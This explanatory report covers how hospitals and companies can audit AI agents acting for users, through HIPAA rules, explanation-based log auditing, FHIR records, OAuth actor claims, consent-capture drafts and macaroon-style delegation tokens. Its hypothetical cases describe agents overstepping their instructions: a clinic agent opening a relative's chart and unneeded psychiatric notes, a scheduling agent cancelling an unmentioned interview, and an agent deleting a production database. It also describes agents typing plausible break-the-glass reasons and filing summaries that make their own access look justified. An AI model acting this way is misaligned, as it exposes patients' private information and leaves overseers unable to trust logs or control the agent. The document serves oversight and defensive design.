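Under HHS guidance, the minimum necessary standard doesn't apply when a care provider requests or receives information to treat someone. This exception covers disclosures and requests, but not a hospital's use of its own records. For internal use, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to limit access to staff who need it for their roles, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a page of common questions.

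A hospital's role-based limits apply when its agent opens a psychiatric note in the hospital's own system, but, oddly, the minimum necessary standard doesn't apply when the agent requests the same note from another hospital to help a physician treat the patient.

Patients can ask for an *accounting of disclosures*, a list of the times a provider gave their information to outsiders in the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and routine operations, and access by the hospital's own staff doesn't count as a disclosure. So a patient couldn't use it to learn that the hospital's AI agent had read a psychiatric note. In 2011 HHS proposed giving patients a fuller report that named everyone who had opened their electronic records, but it never put the proposal into force.

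HHS proposed a broad revision of the Security Rule in January 2025 and hasn't finished it. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reported that HHS had moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the revision from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records, wants HHS to consider starting over with a new proposal. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), it complains that the draft requires encryption and passwords to follow authoritative sources without naming any. Until HHS acts, hospitals work under technical safeguards that it wrote in 2003 and last amended in 2013, long before hospitals used AI agents.

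HHS published a separate revision of the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. In July, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the revision might exempt some disclosures involving health plans from the minimum necessary standard. Such an exemption wouldn't affect how a clinic's own agent uses the clinic's records.

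### Broad access and later review

Residents and medical students can change departments as often as once a week (Fabbri and LeFevre 2011, *Explanation-Based Auditing*), and a rule that locks out the wrong person can interfere with a patient's care. Hospitals therefore typically let many more people open a record than have a legitimate reason to. An earlier, more prescriptive draft of the Security Rule called for access based on context, role or the individual user, according to HHS's commentary on the rule, reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*. In the final rule's access control standard, HHS instead required unique user identification and a procedure for emergency access.

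For especially sensitive records, many hospitals use *break-the-glass* access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. When an employee tries to open the record of a colleague or a celebrity, for instance, the system displays a warning and requires the employee to enter a reason, and sometimes to re-enter their password. It then opens the record and flags the access for review. The employee doesn't have to wait for approval but does have to stop and think, and a reviewer can check the reason they gave.

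Break-the-glass access relies on a warning and a stated reason, and an agent weakens both safeguards. A warning doesn't embarrass it, and it can produce a suitable reason ("scheduled visit, reviewing history") for any record. A hospital should distrust a reason that an agent typed, much as Anthropic keeps agents' explanations away from the auto mode classifier. It would be safer to bar agents from breaking the glass and send the request to the physician, who can give a reason and be held accountable for it.

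Most other accesses get little scrutiny. Fabbri and LeFevre found that hospitals commonly investigated accesses after a complaint or monitored the records of well-known patients. Neither method helps an ordinary patient who doesn't know that anyone looked at their record.

### Linking each access to a reason

Fabbri and LeFevre wanted to supply the missing reasons automatically. They observed that the reason for opening a record is often already in the hospital's database, and they based their method, *explanation-based auditing*, on this. For example, if Dr. Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table lists an appointment between them, the appointment explains the access.

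An *explanation template* is a general database query that traces a path from the patient whose record was opened, through other tables, back to the employee who opened it. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's record, "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Mike, and Dr. Mike and Dr. Dave both work in pediatrics" provides such a path. "Alice had an appointment with someone else" does not, because nothing connects that appointment to Dr. Dave. The software can suggest templates by searching for paths that explain many accesses, and an administrator reviews them before use.

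Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with names and other identifying details removed. The logs recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Each entry listed only the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action.

Nurses rarely appear in the appointments table, so the researchers also used shared patients to infer which employees work together. One group clearly matched the cancer center. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students on rotation there that week.

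| Accesses tested | Evidence used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | The same user's appointment, visit or document, or an earlier access by that user | 90% |
| All, on the seventh day | The same, plus working groups | Over 94% |
| First access by a user to a patient's record | The same user's appointment, visit or document | About 11% |
| First access, on the seventh day | Short, direct links, including laboratory, medication and radiology records | About 34% |
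| First access, on the seventh day | An event involving any employee, with all staff treated as one group | 81% |

Repeat accesses inflate the 94% figure. They made up most of the log, and the method accepts an earlier access as the explanation for a later one. If an employee opens a neighbor's record out of curiosity and opens it again the next day, the method counts only the first access as unexplained. First accesses are a better test, and direct links explained only about a third of them, even with the fuller data. Some of the rest went unexplained because the researchers had no information about appointments outside the study period.

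The study estimated false explanations by mixing in fake accesses that paired random users with random patients. With the working groups set at a fairly broad level, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. But only about three in 10,000 possible user-patient pairs occurred in the real log, so a random pair seldom looks legitimate. People who snoop look up colleagues, relatives and neighbors rather than random patients, and some of those people will be patients of the snooper's own department.

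Even with 94% of accesses explained, a hospital of Michigan's size would have about 270,000 unexplained accesses a week, far too many to check by hand. Later researchers have tried to rank them. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 system by Menon and colleagues that compared each user's accesses with those of similar users. The system showed promise, but it used past data from one site and ignored the time of day and the provider's affiliation. The same paper cites a 2020 review which found that many studies using audit logs lacked the context to interpret an access.

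### Preparing tomorrow's clinic

In a hypothetical case, Dr. Osei, a cardiologist, tells an agent, "Prepare tomorrow's clinic." One of her 20 appointments is with a woman who has had palpitations. The agent opens the woman's test results, her medication list and her psychiatric notes from three years ago. Her chart mentions a brother with heart disease. He is also a patient at the hospital, so the agent opens his chart and adds his diagnosis to her family history.

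Dr. Osei's instruction surely covers opening the woman's chart, but it's less clear whether it covers the psychiatric notes. Some psychiatric drugs affect the heart's rhythm, so the notes could matter, but the medication list might have been enough. If the notes were *psychotherapy notes*, which a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record, HIPAA would normally require the patient's written authorization before Dr. Osei could use them. Ordinary psychiatric notes in the main chart don't have that protection.

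HIPAA doesn't clearly forbid opening the brother's chart, although doing so looks worse. HHS allows providers to use one person's information to treat a family member. Many hospitals have stricter policies, and a physician would usually ask the patient about her brother. Whether the agent had permission depends on the hospital's policy and on what Dr. Osei would reasonably have expected, neither of which is in the access log.

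How much an investigator can learn from the log depends on the identity the agent used.

| Agent's identity | Log entry for the brother's chart | What a reviewer would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Osei's login | Dr. Osei viewed the chart at 7:14 p.m. | Dr. Osei looked up someone who isn't her patient |
| A shared service account | "clinic-prep" viewed the chart at 7:14 p.m. | Some clinic's agent opened it, but any of 200 physicians could have started the task |
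| The agent's own identity, acting for Dr. Osei | The agent viewed the chart for Dr. Osei at 7:14 p.m. | The agent opened it during her task, and she may not have known |

If the agent uses Dr. Osei's login, she could face a disciplinary inquiry over a chart she has never seen. She might show that nobody could read 20 charts in two minutes, but the log would still count against her. The agent's access would also make later reviews less reliable, because if Dr. Osei ever opened the brother's chart herself, it would look like an innocent repeat.

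The service account causes a different problem for explanation-based auditing. "Clinic-prep" has no appointments, so no direct path links a patient to the account, and every chart it opens appears unexplained. A hospital might respond by exempting the account from review. Working groups wouldn't help much, because an account that opens charts for 200 physicians shares patients with all of them and could blur the departmental boundaries that make the groups useful.

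The method works roughly as Fabbri and LeFevre designed it only with the entry that names both Dr. Osei and the agent. The path runs from the patient to the appointment, then to Dr. Osei, and then to the agent acting for her. It explains access to the woman's chart but not the brother's, which is the right result for a first screening. It also explains access to the psychiatric notes, because the appointment accounts equally for everything in the woman's chart.

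### Recording the agent and the physician in FHIR

Hospitals can use an existing format for the more detailed entry. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a data standard from the health standards body HL7, defines two suitable kinds of record. An *AuditEvent* records an event in a system, such as someone reading a chart. A *Provenance* record describes how a piece of data, such as the summary the agent wrote for Dr. Osei, was created.

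| Information | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The acting software | An "agent" entry pointing to a device | An "agent" entry pointing to a device |
| The person represented | A second "agent" entry pointing to the physician | The "onBehalfOf" field |
| The purpose | A purpose-of-use code, such as treatment | A reason code |
| The authorization | The "policy" field, which can identify a policy, a consent or the access token | The "policy" field |
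| The data involved | "Entity" entries for the records opened | "Entity" entries for the sources used |

In FHIR, "agent" means any participant in an event, so the physician is an agent too.

The AuditEvent's "requestor" field is poorly suited to inferred authorization. It marks the participant who initiated the event, and Release 4, the version in wide use in the United States, allows only one participant to be marked. Dr. Osei started the task, but the agent decided to open the brother's chart. Marking Dr. Osei would suggest that she asked for the chart, while marking the agent would leave a reviewer to look elsewhere for her original request. Release 4 allows a hospital to mark nobody when the initiator is unclear, which may be the most accurate choice here.

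The purpose code also doesn't show whether Dr. Osei or the hospital permitted the access. The agent would enter "treatment" for the woman's test results, her psychiatric notes and her brother's chart, and could defend all three entries. In Release 5, published in 2023, HL7 renamed the AuditEvent purpose field "authorization", but it still typically holds a purpose code. A reviewer who reads "authorization: treatment" therefore learns only the claimed purpose of the access.

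Release 5 also added a "basedOn" field, which can link an event to an order, a referral or a task. This is more useful because a reviewer can open the linked order and compare it with the access. If a colleague had referred the patient to Dr. Osei to check whether a psychiatric drug was causing the palpitations, a link to the referral would justify reading the notes. For the brother's chart, the agent could link only to the general task of preparing the clinic. The hospital could store Dr. Osei's exact words as an additional detail in either version, but "prepare tomorrow's clinic" would still need interpreting.

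Comparing the AuditEvents with the Provenance record could reveal unnecessary reading. The AuditEvents list everything the agent opened, and the Provenance record lists the sources of its summary. If the agent opened 60 documents and used 12, a reviewer would have reason to ask why it opened the other 48, although an agent can legitimately open a document that turns out not to be useful. The comparison works only if the software records sources reliably, because a list that the agent wrote from memory would be another unverified explanation.

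### Thousands of charts, each with a plausible reason

Suppose 200 physicians at one hospital each ask an agent to prepare for a clinic of 20 patients. The agents open 4,000 charts overnight. If they open 30 documents per chart, they create 120,000 log entries, which would have increased Michigan's daily total by nearly a fifth.

Later review could still catch agents that open the wrong patient's chart, perhaps more reliably than it catches people. Each agent has a defined task and a list of appointments, so software can flag every chart that isn't on the list. If the agents opened a relative's chart for one patient in 50, the hospital would have 80 flagged charts in the morning, which would take almost seven hours to check at five minutes each. After a few days, the hospital would probably tell the agents not to open relatives' charts, and one change of settings could stop the practice everywhere,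 much faster than retraining 200 physicians.

The same review would do little about agents that read too much of the right patient's chart. The software treats an appointment as a reason to open psychiatric notes as well as blood tests, so if the agents opened psychiatric notes for 400 of the 4,000 patients, it would flag none of them. People have always been able to read too much in this way, but they have limited time. A cardiologist with 20 patients to prepare for won't read three-year-old psychiatric notes without some reason. An agent can read everything in seconds, so the hospital loses this unwritten limit on access.

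Agents can also create the evidence later used to justify their access. Fabbri and LeFevre's templates accept a document written by the user as a reason for opening the record. An agent that opens a chart and files a summary has written such a document, even if nobody wanted one. A hospital that uses these templates for agents should count only evidence that someone other than the agent created before the access, such as an appointment or a referral.

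Reviewing whole tasks would be more informative than reviewing single accesses. A privacy officer could pick ten of the 200 clinics and look at the physician's instruction, every document the agent opened and the finished summaries. If the officer found ten instances of a cardiology agent reading psychiatric notes, they would see a pattern that no single entry shows. The reviewer would need clinical knowledge to decide which notes were relevant, so the review can't be fully automated. A sample of ten clinics could also easily miss something rare, as could the auditor's sample of 25 payments.

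Relying on later review is also harder to justify for scheduled visits. Hospitals leave records open mainly because they can't predict who will need them and because a delay could harm a patient. On Thursday evening the hospital already knows which 20 patients Dr. Osei will see on Friday. It can limit the agent to those charts, exclude psychiatric notes unless she asks for them, and let the agent request anything else. If a request is refused, she loses a few seconds in the morning. An agent in an emergency department would need wider access because nobody knows who will arrive, so the hospital would still depend on later review there.

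The record system can enforce a list like Dr. Osei's only if each chart request shows that it comes from an agent and identifies the physician whose clinic the agent is preparing. The agent would need a credential that names both, since a borrowed login conceals that an agent is making the request and a shared service account doesn't identify the physician.

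## OAuth tokens that name both the user and the agent

An OAuth credential can already name both a physician and her agent. OAuth is a family of internet standards that lets one program use a person's account on another without learning the password. A scheduling app that reads someone's work calendar probably uses it. The standards have included a field for the acting party since 2020, but the ordinary OAuth process leaves it out. Filling it in identifies the agent but doesn't show what the user wanted it to do.

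### How a user grants access

Suppose Maya, a manager, connects an office assistant app to her calendar. OAuth calls the app the *client*. An *authorization server*, which the calendar company often runs itself, handles the sign-in and issues the access token. The process usually goes like this:

1. Maya clicks "Connect calendar". The app sends her browser to the authorization server with the app's ID and the scope it wants, such as "calendar.write".
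2. Maya signs in there, so the app never receives her password.
3. The authorization server shows her a consent page with the app's name and the requested access, and she clicks "Allow".
4. The server sends her browser back to the app with a code that works once.
5. The app trades the code for an access token.
6. The app attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and has a broad enough scope.

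Maya's part ends at step 3. As *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* explains, a key requirement for OAuth was that access could continue while the user was offline. An app can also receive a *refresh token*, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. Maya's click in March may therefore authorize a change to her calendar in December, so a valid token is poor evidence that she wanted that change.

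### Why the log may name only the user

Maya's app has ordinary buttons for editing the calendar, and it also has an agent. Both use the same access token, which could look like this when decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "maya",
  "client_id": "office-assistant",
  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "exp": 1796205600
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, identifies Maya, and "client_id" identifies the app. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the scope and the expiry time (10:00 UTC on December 2, 2026). The calendar service receives this same token whether Maya clicks "Cancel meeting" or the agent decides to cancel the meeting, so its log shows Maya acting through the office assistant in both cases.

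Some companies treat the client ID as the agent's identity. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) calls this implicit delegation and points out that it fails when one registered app runs several agents, or when a request passes through an intermediary.

Agents that operate a web browser are harder still to identify, because they work in the user's own session and bypass the controls on tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, says it is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. One proposed remedy, Web Bot Auth, has the agent's platform sign the agent's web requests. A website could then identify the platform that sent a request, but not what the user had delegated to the agent.

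### Adding the agent to the token

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, or RFC 8693, in 2020. Under this standard, the app can send the authorization server two tokens, one representing Maya and one representing the agent. If the server's policy lets this agent act for Maya, it issues a new token:

```json
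{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "maya",
  "client_id": "office-assistant",
  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "exp": 1796205600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduling-agent"
  }
}
```

The *actor claim*, "act", names the party acting on behalf of the token's subject, so the calendar service can now distinguish the agent's requests from Maya's own.

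Token Exchange doesn't guarantee this result, because the standard also supports impersonation, in which the new token names Maya and omits the agent. Even if the token names the agent, the calendar service has to copy that name into its log. If the service logs only the subject, the entry will look just as it did before. The service should ideally also log the token's unique ID, so that an investigator can trace the token to the authorization server's records.

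When one agent hands work to another, the new token can nest the earlier actor inside the current one. Suppose the scheduling agent passes Maya's request to a second agent that specializes in calendars:

```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "calendar-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "scheduling-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, calendar-agent, is making the request. RFC 8693 limits access decisions to the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". So if Maya's company bars scheduling-agent from canceling meetings, it can't rely on the calendar service to enforce the ban once calendar-agent makes the request. The authorization server has to enforce the ban before it issues the second token.

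An investigator can still read the names of earlier actors, but those names are weaker evidence than the current actor's name. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, and the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that Token Exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors, and propose proofs that each actor signs. These proofs could show that scheduling-agent passed on a task, but not that the task matched what Maya had asked for.

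### Getting consent for a named agent

RFC 8693 doesn't specify how Maya agrees to let a particular agent act for her. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes asking for her agreement during the ordinary consent process. The app's first request would include a "requested_actor" field with the agent's ID, and the consent page would name the agent next to the app and the scope. When the app later traded its code for an access token, it would also submit an "actor_token" proving the agent's identity. The authorization server would check that this was the agent Maya had approved, so a different agent in the same app couldn't use her approval.

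The draft promises explicit user consent, but it says only that the server "MAY" display a consent page and that the page "SHOULD" name the agent. In IETF documents, "MAY" means optional and "SHOULD" means recommended. An investigator therefore can't conclude from the token alone that Maya saw the agent's name. The consent is also broad. The draft's sample token lets an agent called "actor-finance-v1" read email and write to a calendar for an hour, without limiting it to particular messages or events.

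McGuinness addresses the separate problem that companies represent agents inconsistently. In the draft's example, an employee named Alice authorizes an agent to book a business trip, and the request passes from her employer's systems to an outside booking company. Alice remains the subject throughout, and the actor changes only when a different program takes over the request. The profile also records who issued the agent's ID, since two companies could each have an "agent-1". McGuinness leaves each company to decide which agents may act for which users.

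A request to a company may pass through dozens of internal programs. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token, lasting minutes or less, that carries the user's identity and the details of the original request from one program to the next. Each program can detect whether anyone has altered this information. The draft calls the transaction's intent or purpose a key part of this context. However, the software that requests the token supplies the context, so including a purpose doesn't settle the question of coverage. The stated purpose could be "delete event" whether or not Maya wanted the event deleted.

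A transaction token can name Maya even if she started nothing, because the draft lets an internal program start a scheduled job in the name of a user it selects. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that set it to work. These fields would make such cases easier to recognize, although an autonomous agent could leave the second one empty.

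In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how companies can apply existing standards to agents and try to identify what is missing. They don't propose a new protocol.

### Does naming the agent close the audit gap?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* argued in January 2025 that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and whether the agent has the necessary permissions. It proposed one token for the user's identity, another for the agent's, and a *delegation token* that refers to both. The user signs the delegation token, which can carry an expiry time, scope limits and a summary of the agent's goal.

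Identifying the agent can be useful even when nobody is investigating it. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video that the agent can't process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. If the portal had received a statement of the agent's limits, it could have asked a person to review the video.

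Tobin South makes the audit argument more directly in the OpenID Foundation paper. Services often log an agent's requests as if the user had made them, which creates "a black hole for accountability". South argues that logs could "unambiguously record" who authorized an action and which agent performed it if the user and the agent had separate identifiers. The two papers aren't independent, since South led both, and Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the on-behalf-of-user draft, contributed to the second. Still, the argument about attribution is sound, as the case of Dr. Osei's login illustrates.

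The claim about who authorized an *action* is harder to defend. Suppose Maya writes to her agent, "Find an hour tomorrow for Ben and me to go over the budget." She and Ben have no free hour in common, so the agent cancels her 2 p.m. interview with a job candidate, which she never mentioned, and books Ben instead. It uses the token that names both Maya and the agent.

| Question | Answer from the token |
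|---|---|
| Who acted? | scheduling-agent |
| For whom? | Maya |
| With what access? | "calendar.write", until 10:00 UTC on December 2 |
| Did what Maya said cover the cancellation? | No answer |

The actor claim shows the recruiting team that the agent canceled the interview, when they would otherwise probably assume Maya had done it herself. But "calendar.write" permits creating, moving and canceling events, so the token is as valid for canceling the interview she didn't mention as for scheduling the budget meeting she asked for. To determine whether she authorized the cancellation, somebody would have to decide whether "find an hour" includes canceling something else to free one.

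South notes that a button click is a "clear, auditable grant of intent", but an agent has to interpret its instructions. Explicit delegation therefore identifies the user and the agent behind an action, but the log can still omit whether the user authorized it.

### Stating the action in advance

OAuth also has a more precise alternative to broad scopes. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RFC 9396, define a field called "authorization_details" for a structured description of what the client may do. For Maya's request, it could contain this:

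```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "calendar_event",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "date": "2026-12-03",
      "attendees": ["maya", "ben"]
    }
  ]
}
```

If the calendar service enforced these details, it would refuse to cancel the interview, because "create" is the only permitted action. An auditor could also see that the cancellation was outside the authorization, without interpreting Maya's sentence. But the standard supplies only the format, so the calendar company would have to define an event type like this one and write software to check it.

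More importantly, somebody has to state the permitted action before the agent takes it. Maya didn't know that her request would conflict with the interview, and the agent discovered the conflict only after looking at the calendar. A cautious developer might anticipate full calendars and request permission to create, move or cancel any event that day. The token would then permit the cancellation again, and the auditor would still have to work out what Maya had meant.

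Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, raise a more general form of this objection. A token's contents don't change after the server issues it, but an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. They would limit the resources an agent can reach and check its authority at each request, including conditions such as whether the user is on the company network. A rule that an agent may edit proposals but not budgets is much shorter than a list of every acceptable edit. A similar rule could keep Maya's agent away from interviews, but it wouldn't protect a dentist appointment unless someone had thought to include it.

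*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* also prefers limits on resources (*resource scoping*) to limits on tasks. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a read-only rule on a folder, but an open-ended task is hard to express as a set of operations. The paper suggests that users write restrictions in plain language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and then review those rules. But it acknowledges that the model may mistranslate an ambiguous instruction, that users may miss subtle errors, and that longer rules are harder to review.

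South suggests something similar for agents that handle whole tasks. A user approves "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", and the system turns this into specific permissions. The user has explicitly approved the sentence, but the permissions are still inferred. An auditor would need both the sentence and the permissions, along with evidence of which one the user saw.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would preserve that evidence. The agent proposes a policy in Rego, a language for writing access rules. The authorization server shows the user an interpretation of the policy. Once the user confirms, the server signs a record of the confirmation and includes it in the token. In the draft's example, the record contains the displayed text ("Add items under $50 to cart"), the user's button click, and the time. It also contains a "semantic_expansion_level"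 field, set to "medium", which apparently describes how far the system expanded on the user's words.

An auditor could compare the agent's action with the text the user approved, which makes this record much more useful than a scope. But even the draft's short example is open to dispute. The $50 limit in the text could apply to each item or to the whole cart. A sample policy elsewhere in the draft allows amounts up to and including $50, so an item costing exactly $50 would satisfy that policy but not the text. The token also remains valid for more than 13 hours after the click, so if the limit applies to each item, an agent could add many $49 items in that time.

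The agent also drafts the policy, so if it misinterprets the request, the user may have to catch the mistake on the consent page. In Maya's case, a record that she had approved "Schedule a budget meeting with Ben tomorrow" would be no clearer about the interview than her original message. A record that she had approved "Cancel tomorrow's 2 p.m. interview" would show that she authorized the cancellation, but the agent couldn't have proposed that text until it found the conflict.

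### Asking again at the moment of action

The agent could therefore stop when it finds the conflict and get Maya's approval. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way for the service to require this. They start from the observation that an access token may be too little to establish that a particular operation is acceptable. For the interview, their procedure would work like this:

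1. The agent asks the calendar service to cancel the interview, using its ordinary token.
2. The service refuses for the moment and returns a signed *challenge*, which describes the cancellation and explains why it needs approval.
3. The agent passes the challenge to Maya's app, which forwards it to the authorization server. If anyone alters the challenge on the way, the signature no longer matches.
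4. The authorization server determines who has to approve the cancellation and contacts that person.
5. If the person agrees, the server issues a token that describes this cancellation in the RFC 9396 format.
6. The agent repeats its request with the new token.

The calendar service writes the description, so the agent can't present the cancellation as routine tidying. If the recruiting team owns the interview, the authorization server can send the request to a recruiter instead of Maya. Either way, the log could contain an explicit authorization for this cancellation, although its value as evidence depends on whether the approver read the request.

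The service can't count on every agent to support this procedure. Under the draft, it may return a challenge only if the agent has signaled that it can handle one, or if the service has learned this some other way. With other agents, the service must either accept the cancellation or refuse it outright.

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated July 28, makes authorization optional. Its "step-up" procedure applies when a token lacks a required scope, not when a person should confirm an action. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production database. The user granted the "admin:write" scope three hours earlier, so the token is sufficient and the deletion goes ahead. According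 to WorkOS, the protocol gives servers no standard way to require that a human first confirm they are still there.

A server could build its own confirmation step using *elicitation*, an MCP feature that South says can send the user to a trusted web page to give consent. But each server's developer would have to add it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July version also advises apps to keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more. This is convenient during a long task, but the agent may keep access it needed only for earlier steps, which makes the token's scope even less informative about the current step.

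Asking again interrupts the user. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to "reallocate budget to maximize click-through rate", which could lead to hundreds of changes within seconds. If 300 of them needed approval, at five seconds each, the analyst would spend 25 minutes approving them. The analyst would probably stop reading long before the end, much as the Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had answered many prompts.

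Delay is another drawback. Maya may be in a meeting when the request arrives, and Ben's free hour could disappear before she answers. South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that sends the approval request to the user's phone and lets the agent do other work in the meantime, although the cancellation still has to wait for Maya's approval.

A system can reduce both drawbacks by asking only about important actions, but it may choose badly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* warns that misjudging which actions need approval leads either to too many prompts or to serious actions going unnoticed. Rosomakho and colleagues propose a procedure in which the service decides which actions need approval. The calendar service has the details of the interview, including the outside guest, but it doesn't have Maya's message. If she had written "Cancel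 my 2 p.m. interview and book Ben instead", the service might still have asked her to confirm what she had just requested.

A reasonable compromise for a calendar would be to let the agent create events freely but require approval before it cancels or moves a meeting that involves other people. If the agent makes 40 changes a week and four need approval, Maya answers four requests instead of 40. The broad scope still authorizes the other 36, but she can undo most of them without inconveniencing anyone.

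### Which proposals are standards

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. An *individual draft* has no formal backing. A working group can adopt a draft and develop it, but the IETF's steering group must approve the result before it becomes a standard.

| Proposal | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange, RFC 8693 | IETF | Published standard |
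| Rich Authorization Requests, RFC 9396 | Lodderstedt and colleagues | Published standard |
| Transaction Tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Version 11, from July 2026; the working group has reached consensus and plans to send it to the steering group in December |
| AI agent authentication and authorization | Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group, which has replaced it with its own draft |
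| Integration framework with consent evidence | Liu and colleagues | Individual draft; expires January 7, 2027 |
| Transaction authorization challenge | Rosomakho and colleagues | Individual draft; expires December 27, 2026 |
| Signed actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft; expires December 17, 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft; expired November 23, 2026 |
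| OAuth Actor Profile | McGuinness | Individual draft; expired November 1, 2026 |
| On-behalf-of-user consent | Senarath and Dissanayaka | Individual draft; expired February 2026 |

A draft can expire without being rejected, and its authors can submit a new version or take the idea elsewhere. McGuinness, for example, is also an author of the transaction authorization challenge. A company can already name agents in its tokens with RFC 8693 and, where its services support it, describe permitted actions with RFC 9396. To preserve the text a user approved, or to get fresh approval for a single action, the company would have to build on an individual draft that may change or expire.

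## Delegation tokens limited to a task

An OAuth token can list every agent that handled Maya's request and still give the last agent as much access as the first. If the scheduling agent passes a "calendar.write" token to a sub-agent that only has to look up free hours, the sub-agent can cancel meetings too. Some token formats can prevent this through *attenuation*, the rule that a party can pass on some or all of its authority but can't add to it. They enforce the rule with cryptography, so a service can check it without trusting the agents.

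### How a macaroon works

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the *macaroon* in 2014 as a more precise kind of web cookie. Any holder can add restrictions, called *caveats*, to the token, and the service honors it only if the request satisfies all of them.

The design uses a *keyed hash*, written HMAC(key, message), which turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Anyone who has both can compute the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

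Suppose the calendar service has a secret key K and issues Maya's app a macaroon with the identifier "id". The service computes the first signature from K. After that, whoever adds a caveat uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

```
s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)
```

Each holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. For Maya's request to find an hour with Ben, the chain could look like this:

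| Holder | Caveat added before the holder received it | Signature held | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's app | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) | Anything in Maya's calendar |
| Scheduling agent | c₁: "date = 2026-12-03" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) | Read, create, move or cancel events on December 3 |
| Sub-agent | c₂: "action = read" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) | Read events on December 3 |

The sub-agent presents the identifier, both caveats and s₂. The service recomputes the three signatures in order, starting from K, and compares the last one with s₂. It then checks that the request concerns December 3 and only reads events.

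To drop "action = read" from the list, the sub-agent would need s₁, the signature for the shorter list, which it can't recover from s₂. Changing the date fails too, because the service would compute a different signature. But the sub-agent can add a caveat, such as a five-minute time limit, because s₂ is the only key it needs.

Macaroons have some weaknesses as evidence. The caveats don't show who added them, so an auditor would need other records to fill in the "Holder" column. Checking the signatures requires K, and anyone with K could have created the macaroon, so the calendar company couldn't use it to prove anything against Maya. A stolen copy also works for the thief unless a caveat ties it to a particular agent.

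### Biscuit, AIP and HDP

Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the chain of blocks in a *Biscuit* token. The issuer signs the first block with the matching private key. A holder adds restrictions by appending a block signed with a temporary key, which the previous block's signature authenticates. A room-booking company could therefore verify Maya's token without being able to issue tokens for her calendar. Holders write restrictions in a small logic language, which allows rules like "cancel only events that Maya created". But because the keys are temporary, an ordinary block still doesn't identify the agent that added it.

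According to Zhou and Zhang, the *Agent Identity Protocol* (AIP) uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to individual calls to tools or other agents. An auditor could match such a credential to one cancellation, whereas the scheduling agent's macaroon would cover every change the agent made on December 3.

The *Human Delegation Provenance* (HDP) protocol focuses on the origin of the delegation chain. Its token ties a person's approval to one session, and each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, so an auditor can follow the entries from the last agent back to the person. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry standards group, explains that the basis for an agent's authority becomes unclear if nobody can reconstruct the chain to the original principal.

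### What an unbroken chain proves

If the calendar service checks the whole chain before each action, an auditor can conclude that the sub-agent stayed within the permissions the scheduling agent gave it, and that the scheduling agent passed on no more than it had received from Maya's app.

The auditor can't conclude that the first grant matched what Maya meant. Her app gave the scheduling agent full control of December 3. If the agent cancels her interview with the job candidate, it breaks no caveat, and every signature is still valid.

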